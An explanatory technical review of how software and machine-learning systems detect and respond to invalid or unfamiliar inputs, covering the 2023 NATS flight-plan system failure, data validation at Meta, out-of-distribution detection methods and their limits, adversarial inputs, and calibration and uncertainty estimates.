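The impossible result triggered a critical exception, an error that halts normal processing. FPRSA-R disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had shut down about 20 seconds after the plan arrived, at 08:32. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it against hardware faults, but it ran the same software and so produced the same error.

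Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. Capacity fell from about 800 plans an hour, typical of a busy period, to about 60. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, but the data grew less accurate as flights changed. It began restricting traffic at 11:00. About 2,000 fewer flights than forecast used UK airspace that day, roughly a quarter of the total. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations. The review panel estimated that it cost airlines about £65 million and that the total cost was likely £75 million to £100 million.

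The system feeding FPRSA-R removed a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R had processed it, so each time engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived first and shut the program down again. The error log did not identify the plan. About four hours into the failure, NATS called the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers recognised that a single message was arriving repeatedly and had it moved to a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

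FPRSA-R correctly detected that the route it had derived was impossible, since no flight can leave a country's airspace before entering it. But the flight plan was valid, and the program had misread it. The program had no way to tell an impossible plan from a possible one that it had misread, and it treated the conflict as a sign of corrupt data. It then stopped processing all flight plans, although only one needed a person's attention.

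NATS (2023) defended the shutdown nine days later, arguing that the system could not reject the plan when the effect of doing so was unknown, and could not pass possibly wrong information to controllers. NATS later told the review panel that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The manufacturer added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages amend earlier ones.

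These concerns are real, but they do not require a total shutdown. A plan held for staff to review is not lost, and staff already corrected by hand the few plans the system rejected on a normal day. A program could set the first such plan aside and shut down only if several more failed in the same way. The panel concluded that the design should have isolated the plan.

A later test strengthened that conclusion. In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the original 2018 version of the software on the same flight plan. The software sent the plan for manual handling and continued processing the others. That version had a separate check for an exit that came before the entry, which NATS had not known about. The check disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote that part of the code in 2021. NATS's design document also described a safeguard that would have stopped the program from looking for an exit among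 waypoints before the entry, but neither version contained it.

More testing might not have revealed the problem. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold at once, and that combination had not occurred in about 15 million real flight plans or in more than 400,000 test plans for the 2021 version. The permanent repair adds the missing safeguard, so this confusion cannot recur, but it does not protect against other errors that no one has thought of. To handle those, the program needs a way to set aside any plan it cannot process. The CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure the system keeps running when an unforeseen error occurs.

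### Checking the data that machine-learning systems use

Bad data can worsen a machine-learning model's answers and also the next version of the model, if it is trained on those data. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, which retrains many of its models every few hours or days. If a new release of the Facebook app has no sound, the data on whether users have muted their videos will be wrong, and the model that ranks posts may do worse. A model retrained on those data may also do badly once the sound is back. Testing the new model before release may not help, because the test examples probably come from the same faulty data.

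Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) warn in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that input errors can cancel out any gains in a model's speed and accuracy. A common defence is a schema, a list of each field's type and permitted range, such as a rule that an age must be a non-negative number. Shankar and colleagues call schemas necessary but not sufficient, since most systems that have them still suffer from corrupted data. For example, a yes-or-no field such as "muted" can hold the wrong value and still pass the check. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues add in *Automated data validation in machine learning systems* that even subtle changes in the input can make a model behave unpredictably.

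Hand-written limits work best for a few quantities that engineers understand well, such as the angle of an aircraft's wing. A model at Meta may use tens of thousands of features, the separate pieces of data it calculates its answer from. The engineers responsible for the model often did not create these features and may not know what values to expect. Even rare false alarms add up. If each of 10,000 features sets off one false alarm every 1,000 days, the engineers will receive ten a day.

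Meta's engineers had a simple rule that alerted them when the share of filled-in values for a feature dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that they silenced it. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work and they eventually abandoned the method. Many alarms in such systems come from real changes that do not matter, because a model can often lose an unimportant feature without becoming less accurate. Acting on every alarm would also do harm, because the model in use goes out of date when a check blocks retraining too often. But a check that blocks retraining too rarely lets a broken model replace a good one.

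Fixed limits also go out of date as people's behaviour changes. One remedy that Shankar and colleagues describe is to recalculate them every day from the previous week. The permitted range is

average of the last 7 days ± *z* × standard deviation of the last 7 days,

where the standard deviation measures how much the values vary and *z* sets how strict the check is. Suppose the share of filled-in values over a week was 96, 95, 97, 96, 95, 97 and 96%. The average is 96 and the standard deviation about 0.76, so with *z* = 3 the check accepts anything from about 93.7 to 98.3%. It would catch a fall to 90%, which the 30% rule would miss. But if nobody repairs the fault for a week, all seven values in the average will be faulty ones, and the check will accept 90% as normal.

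Meta's eventual system, GATE, groups related features and compares each day's data separately with data from many earlier days, so that it can compare a Monday with other Mondays. In a test on Instagram data, the share of its alarms that were correct was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Other tools save engineers from writing the rules themselves. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes software that examines a large dataset and suggests constraints for it.

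Unlike limits that an engineer derives from physics, limits that a program derives from past data show what has been usual, not what is possible. Correct data can therefore fall outside them. On a shopping day such as Black Friday, for example, clicks on advertisements can rise far above the previous week's range.

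## Anomaly detection: is this input unlike the data seen before?

Recalculating a permitted range from last week's data is a simple form of anomaly detection. The program learns what the usual data look like and flags whatever differs from them. Researchers have extended this idea to photographs, recordings and text, for which nobody could list the permitted values. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which can take almost any value in a sensible picture.

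Much of this work is on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from outside the training distribution. Even a perfect OOD detector would not reliably detect nonsense. It would flag a good X-ray from a new type of scanner and accept readings from a sensor that was already miscalibrated when engineers collected the training data.

### From a score to a verdict

A detector gives each input a single number, the anomaly score, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes this pairing of score and threshold as the common aim of otherwise very different methods.

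Developers seldom have examples of the strange inputs a system will meet, so they often set the threshold with familiar ones. They can score 1,000 familiar examples that they kept out of training and put the threshold just above the 990th lowest score. About 1% of later familiar inputs will then cause false alarms. This procedure does not control how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches, because developers cannot know beforehand how those inputs will score.

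### Common anomaly scores

One kind of score uses probability density, which measures how much probability a model places around a point. If the temperature of a living room follows a bell curve with an average of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the density is about 0.2 per degree at 20 degrees and 0.002 at 26. The usual score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the density at the input x, so a low density gives a high score. For pictures, the density comes from a generative model, a network that learns the training distribution well enough to produce new examples.

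Other scores measure the distance to known examples. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel, so developers usually compare features, the numbers that a classifier computes just before it scores the labels. If z stands for the features of the input and z₍ₖ₎ for those of the *k*-th closest training example, the nearest-neighbour score is

‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

the straight-line distance between them. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far the input is from an average μ, and allows for the way the features vary together:

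√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how closely it moves with the others. Suppose two thermometers in one room usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. On Monday both read two standard deviations above average. On Tuesday one reads two above and the other two below. The straight-line distance from the average is the same on both days, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 on Monday and 8.9 on Tuesday. The covariance matrix, estimated from data, replaces a consistency rule that an engineer would otherwise write. With a classifier, developers calculate the distance to the average of each class and use the smallest.

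Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noticed that the features a network computes for unfamiliar inputs crowd around a single point. Before training, the features of all inputs lie close together. Training then moves the features of familiar inputs away but hardly moves those of unfamiliar ones. The researchers located the point by feeding random noise to the network, and classed an input as unfamiliar if its features lay close to that point.

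Reconstruction scores use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, on the assumption that the network rebuilds only familiar things well. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, used a variant to locate the unfamiliar part of a picture. They covered one region at a time, had the network fill it in, and compared the result with the original. This was one of the two most promising of the five methods they tried.

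However, a model can also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an image generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures, none of which were in its training data.

The cheapest scores come straight from a classifier. The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely label, and a low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the raw scores o₁, o₂ and so on, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

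−log(exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … ).

Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95% whether the raw scores are 4 and 1 or −4 and −7. The energy, however, is about −4 for the first pair and +4 for the second, and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Energy still cannot distinguish an aeroplane from a cat if both get raw scores of 4 and 1.

### AUROC

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the area as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input ranks as more anomalous than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half.

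Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than unfamiliar ones.

A second common measure is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A detector that could not distinguish the two would score 95%.

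### The most probable input can be a strange one

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet nobody will ever see it. Real sequences have about 600 heads. Any particular sequence with 600 heads is about 10⁷⁰ times less probable than 1,000 heads, but sequences with about 600 heads are so numerous that together they account for nearly all the probability. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads as normal.

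Densities behave in the same way. Suppose each sample is a set of 1,000 numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the origin, where every number is zero. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000, and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. The density at that distance is lower than at the origin by a factor of about 10²¹⁷, but nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 units away because that region has so much more volume than the region near the origin.

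One remedy is to test for typicality instead of high density. A typicality test accepts an input only if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over familiar data and ε sets how strict the test is. The test rejects the origin, because its density is far too high. However, it accepts the point at which all 1,000 numbers equal 1. That point is exactly √1,000 from the origin and so has a typical density, although nobody would take a thousand identical numbers for random draws.

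Li and colleagues point out that typicality depends on which property a developer measures. The origin is highly atypical in its distance from the centre, but its 1,000 numbers have a typical average, because the average is close to zero in real samples too.

### Unfamiliar pictures with higher likelihoods

The problem also occurs with real pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They expected the house numbers to have lower likelihoods (densities under the model) than the CIFAR-10 pictures, but the likelihoods were higher. A model trained on pictures of clothes gave a similar result for handwritten digits. The table shows the average likelihoods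 in bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean higher likelihoods.

| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The gap of about one bit applies to each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture, so on average the pictures of house numbers had densities about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as those of the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other types of generative model and with other pairs of collections. It did not occur when they trained on the house numbers and tested on the animals and vehicles.

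*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) repeated the test with a newer type of model. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105, so the model gave the house number a higher likelihood than the animal or vehicle in about nine pairs out of ten. It gave the highest likelihoods to simple pictures with plain backgrounds. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, others errors in the learned densities, and others the influence of fine pixel patterns that have little to do with a picture's subject.

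Bomatter and colleagues also proposed Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method that does not use the likelihood. Their model turns random noise into pictures through reversible steps, so it can also convert any picture into a set of noise values. For a familiar picture, these values should look like independent draws from a bell curve. SITN checks whether they follow that curve and whether they form patterns, so a thousand identical values would fail.

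With the model trained on CIFAR-10, SITN scored 0.946 on house numbers, against 0.790 for the typicality test. On celebrity faces, SITN scored 0.671 and the typicality test scored 0.421, which is worse than chance. SITN is weak on pictures with plain backgrounds, which leave flat patches in the noise even when the picture comes from CIFAR-10.

### Density depends on how the data are described

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model that matched the true density exactly would not be enough to detect anomalies reliably. A density is probability per unit of some quantity, so it changes when the unit does.

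Suppose a warehouse stores cubic crates with edges of up to one metre, and an edge length of x metres has probability density 2x. An 80 cm edge then has four times the density of a 20 cm edge. If the database records volumes instead, a small change in x changes the recorded value, x³, by 3x² times as much, so the density becomes 2x/(3x²), or 2/(3x). The 20 cm crate now has four times the density of the 80 cm crate. A detector that flags low densities would therefore flag small crates if the database records edge lengths and large crates if it records volumes, even though the crates and their probabilities are the same.

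This calculation uses the change-of-variables formula. If f turns one description into another without losing information, the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where det J(x), the Jacobian determinant, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a suitable f gives every point the same density. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then separate any input from any other. They propose as a principle that, with unlimited data, such a change of description should not alter which inputs count as anomalous. Density-based methods violate it.

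Even if nobody would describe photographs in such a contrived way, someone still has to choose between pixels, compressed files and a network's features, and Le Lan and Dinh want the assumptions behind that choice stated openly. In an example from Li and colleagues, a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, which is useless for spotting animals that are neither.

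Bayes' rule shows what is missing. The probability that an input x comes from an unfamiliar source is

P(unfamiliar | x) = P(unfamiliar) × p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x).

Changing how the inputs are described multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But calculating the ratio requires p(x | unfamiliar), a model of the unfamiliar inputs, which a developer with only familiar data does not have. Li and colleagues found that improving p(x) alone can even make detection worse. When they deliberately made a density model of a network's features fit the familiar data less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

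### What scores from a classifier measure

Most of the paper by Li and colleagues concerns detectors built on classifiers. They object that these detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different source. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training examples, and confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign. An input from a different source can have ordinary features and get a confident label.

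In a small demonstration, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was then tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features did not capture the difference.

The same happens with larger classifiers. The researchers took four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of pictures from outside its categories. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector has no unfamiliar pictures to learn from, so the oracle's score estimates the best that any method using those features could achieve. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate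 the two groups cleanly. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because the oracle draws only a straight boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

The second source of error was irrelevant features: a network computes hundreds of features, and only some of them help separate a given collection from ImageNet. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures to select the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one collection made detection worse on the others, so a developer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive cannot choose the right combination in advance.

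Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar, because classifiers can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is unsure even though the picture is familiar. Using confidence to separate such pictures from unfamiliar ones gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures belong to none of the 1,000 categories, yet the networks were as confident about them as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three collections, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. The energy score and two similar measures also accepted more than 60%.

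Text gave a worse result. The researchers tested a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave it sentence pairs drawn entirely from image captions. The same threshold accepted about 95% of these, which is no better than chance. The test also shows that unfamiliar input isn't necessarily wrong, because the captions were sensible sentences and the model could plausibly do the task.

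### Larger models and training on outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied pictures learn more features, some of which happen to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues found that detection improves only slowly as a result. By their oracle measure, even the largest network they tested, trained on pictures from across the internet, had an irreducible error of over 5% on the hardest collection. The best available score also performed well below the oracle, because the irrelevant features remained.

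Some large networks did much better, but their wider training had included the supposedly unfamiliar categories. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models and finds that a basic level of accuracy helps detection, but further accuracy gains from sophisticated training can leave detection unchanged or make it worse.

Another proposal, outlier exposure, also trains the classifier on extra pictures from outside its categories, rewarding it for giving every label the same probability on them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most collections of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects, such as blurred or noisy ones, because the training had made it less confident on pictures that it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

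Adding an "unknown" label has a similar limit. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "unknown". It correctly treated bottles and cans as unknown, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Trust The Typical* (2026) raises the same problem with artificial outliers for language models, since somebody has to anticipate the threats before generating examples of them.

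None of these measures supplies the missing information about unforeseen inputs. Li and colleagues also doubt that detection is always the right goal. A hospital with a new scanner may prefer a model that still reads the images correctly over one that flags every image as different.

### Tests published in 2026

An experiment with brain recordings supports the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They then altered the test recordings in ways that happen in practice, such as swapping electrodes or supplying 200 measurements a second to a model designed for 100.

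Scores from the classifier were mostly close to chance. The maximum softmax probability had AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.75 across 15 alterations. Two of SITN's three inventors were testing it here on new data. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.998 and exceeded 0.9 for ten of the alterations. Likelihood again failed on smooth inputs. When the researchers filtered out the fast waves, its AUROC fell to 0.016, meaning it almost always rated a filtered recording as more familiar than an unaltered one.

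The researchers then had the system decline to classify recordings that looked unfamiliar, those with an uncertain label, or both. Coverage is the share of recordings it still classified.

| What the system rejects | Coverage, unaltered only | Accuracy, unaltered only | Coverage, half altered | Accuracy, half altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar recordings (SITN) | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
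| Uncertain labels (softmax) | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Rejecting uncertain labels raised accuracy on ordinary recordings but gave little protection against altered ones, while SITN did the reverse. The maximum softmax probability is therefore useful for predicting mistakes on familiar data but poor at detecting unfamiliar data. The alterations were artificial, and results may differ for changes that are harder to define, such as a new group of patients.

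Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports a gap like the one between the oracle and real detectors. In 19 tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data closed the gap. A poor result can come from a faulty test as well as a faulty detector. The study began with a detector that scored only 0.326 at recognising office memos as unfamiliar documents, but the memos had been in its training data, so it had correctly treated them as familiar. When Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

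The features a classifier has learned to use also affect which anomalies its detector detects. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled foreign marks by colour in 11,355 images from three collections, including photographs of skin. Detectors typically found subtle marks more easily when the marks were similar in colour to the region that the classifier relies on. The name refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes overlooked a person in a gorilla costume.

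### What familiar examples alone can teach

Fang and colleagues studied the mathematical limits of OOD detection in a 2022 conference paper and a longer 2024 version. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the best available detector. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources in a stated set.

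"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar data sources. One obstacle is that the sources may overlap. If the same input can come from either source, its content does not reveal which one produced it. Learning can also be impossible when the sources never overlap. For detectors built from a standard type of neural network, and sources that do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection can still be learned in some narrower settings, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

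*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a lack of overlap between the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, because a finite set of examples always leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs might lie. This holds even under a looser definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the sources, and it disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if the two sources are always more than some known distance τ apart, or if they do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

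If unfamiliar inputs are known to lie more than τ from every training example, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never miss an unfamiliar one. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as new examples fill the gaps. This method is the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 and a threshold of τ.

This depends mainly on the assumption of a known gap. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no gap between cats and dogs in its features. The number of examples needed can also be impractically large. Placing one example at every tenth of a unit takes 10 examples along a line, 100 in a square and 10³⁰⁷² in a space with one dimension for each number in a small picture. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the worst cases lack.

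### When bad inputs are rare

The rarer bad inputs are, the more false alarms a detector raises for each one it catches. Suppose 10 inputs in a million are bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On average, it catches 9.9 of the 10 bad inputs but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 good ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

In general, if π is the share of bad inputs, d the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of good inputs that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

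dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good input in 100,000. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one unfamiliar input with one familiar input at a time, regardless of how common each kind is.

In the EEG experiment, half of the recordings in the mixed test were altered, and the figures in the table imply that about 98% of SITN's alarms were correct. If only one recording in a thousand were altered, about 6% of SITN's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

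A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Two independent detectors that each flag 1% of good inputs would both flag only 0.01% of them, or about 100 in a million. If the system acted only when both flagged an input, roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. But in practice, detectors are rarely independent, because both may well flag a valid but unusual input.

### Deliberate attacks

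The unfamiliar inputs described so far arose by accident. An attacker can instead create an adversarial input by making small changes to an ordinary one so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The attacker can also choose changes that the anomaly detector fails to flag.

Detecting inputs altered to fool a classifier is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to reject them. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved this in work published in 2022. Suppose a system either rejects or correctly classifies every input within some distance of a genuine one. It can then be used to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is correct whenever a genuine input has been altered by up to half that distance. Given an altered input, the new classifier searches everything within the half distance for an input that the original system accepts, and gives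 that input's label. The search will succeed because the genuine original, which the system accepts, is in range. Any input it finds lies within the full distance of the original, so its label is correct.

The proof does not supply a usable classifier because the search would take far too long. But it does mean that anyone who claims to have a highly reliable detector of adversarial inputs is also claiming, in principle, to have solved the long-standing problem of classifying them correctly.

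## Uncertainty and abstention: when a model may decline to answer

Besides checking its input for anomalies, a system can estimate how likely its answer is to be right and abstain if the probability is too low. Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer, whether by saying so, asking for more information or passing the case on. Whether abstaining protects a system against nonsensical inputs depends on what the estimate measures.

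### Calibration

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right, so that about 800 of every 1,000 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that calibration is separate from accuracy. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

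Training usually rewards honest probabilities. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Suppose 70% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show cats and the model states a probability of p for "cat". Its average penalty is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p².

When a model gives the same confidence for every answer in a set, and 70% of the answers are right, its average penalty depends on the confidence it gives. If the penalty is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the average is 0.30 at 100% confidence, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.21, the lowest possible value, at 70%. The penalty that most classifiers use, based on the logarithm of the probability, is also lowest on average when the confidence matches the true frequency. But both penalties cover only the training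 examples, so neither corrects a cat-or-dog classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane.

Calibration is an average over all of a model's answers, so a calibrated model can still be confident when it answers meaningless inputs. If a model gives 10,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, and 9,500 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, even if 100 of the 500 errors are answers to meaningless inputs. If every input were a picture of an aeroplane, a cat-or-dog classifier would always be wrong. Its confidence would have to be zero to be calibrated, but softmax cannot give its top label zero confidence.

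### Randomness and lack of knowledge

A coin that has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Someone might also say 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. More tosses would hardly change the first forecast but could change the second a great deal. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the usual definitions in *Position*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from data that are noisy or lack the necessary details, and no better model can remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it.

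A single probability of 50% does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. One way to tell is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on the same examples, with different random starting values and a different example order for each. They averaged the networks' probabilities to get the ensemble's prediction. The networks should agree when the training data determine the answer, but may differ when the data leave it open, because each network generalises differently.

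The usual calculation measures uncertainty by entropy. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at 50% and zero when one label has 100%. The total splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them.

Suppose two networks each assign "cat" a probability of 50%. The average prediction is also 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 1 bit too, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one network instead assigns "cat" 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit counts as epistemic.

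Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As they added networks, the entropy of the average prediction rose on letters but stayed low on digits. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike digits and agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1. When all the networks in an ensemble have learned the same feature, such as a single vertical stroke, they give the same wrong answer as one network would, so comparing their predictions does not reveal that the input is unfamiliar.

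### Problems with separating the two

Even in simple cases, researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left. A third school measures the distance from the training data, as an anomaly detector does, and would need more information to say how uncertain the learner is.

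The measured values are also hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the epistemic ones, which were supposed to serve that purpose. Estimated epistemic uncertainty can also disappear as a network grows large, an effect that *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls epistemic collapse.

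Another weakness appears when every member of the ensemble is the wrong kind of model. If the true relationship is a curve and the members can fit only straight lines, their lines will be nearly the same. This agreement suggests that there is little left to learn, and the remaining error looks like noise. Another position paper, *Position* (2025), concludes from this problem that the leading estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. The dispute was still open in November 2026, when *Position* (2026) reported growing doubts about whether the two categories cover all uncertainty.

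For abstention, how uncertainty is classified matters less than the result. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend choosing the task first and then the uncertainty estimates that serve it. Some systems, such as the one in the EEG experiment, abstain if the input looks unfamiliar or its label is uncertain.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

All these methods depend on the assumption that a meaningless input will produce low confidence or disagreement. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that this assumption can fail badly. They started with random images, altered them at random, kept the versions that raised a network's confidence in some label, and repeated this over many generations. For a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked like static to people but that the network labelled as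 digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

A network trained on photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with static. After the researchers evolved the static for 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence was about 22%, though images for 45 categories reached 99% or more. When they evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of the patterns contained a feature of the category without the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. The network had learned what distinguishes a baseball from the other 999 categories, and the stitching was enough for it to label the image a baseball.

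Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit network with an extra category for fooling images. The network learned to recognise the old ones, but the same search produced new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. The study shows that such images are easy to find by searching, but not how often they occur by accident.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that overconfidence on extreme inputs is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores change at constant rates. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it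 outwards in a straight line. Because the line crosses a finite number of borders, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, unless two labels' scores change at exactly the same rate.

As the gap between the highest score and the others grows, the confidence approaches 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this rise. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because inputs with a large enough gap pass any threshold below 100%.

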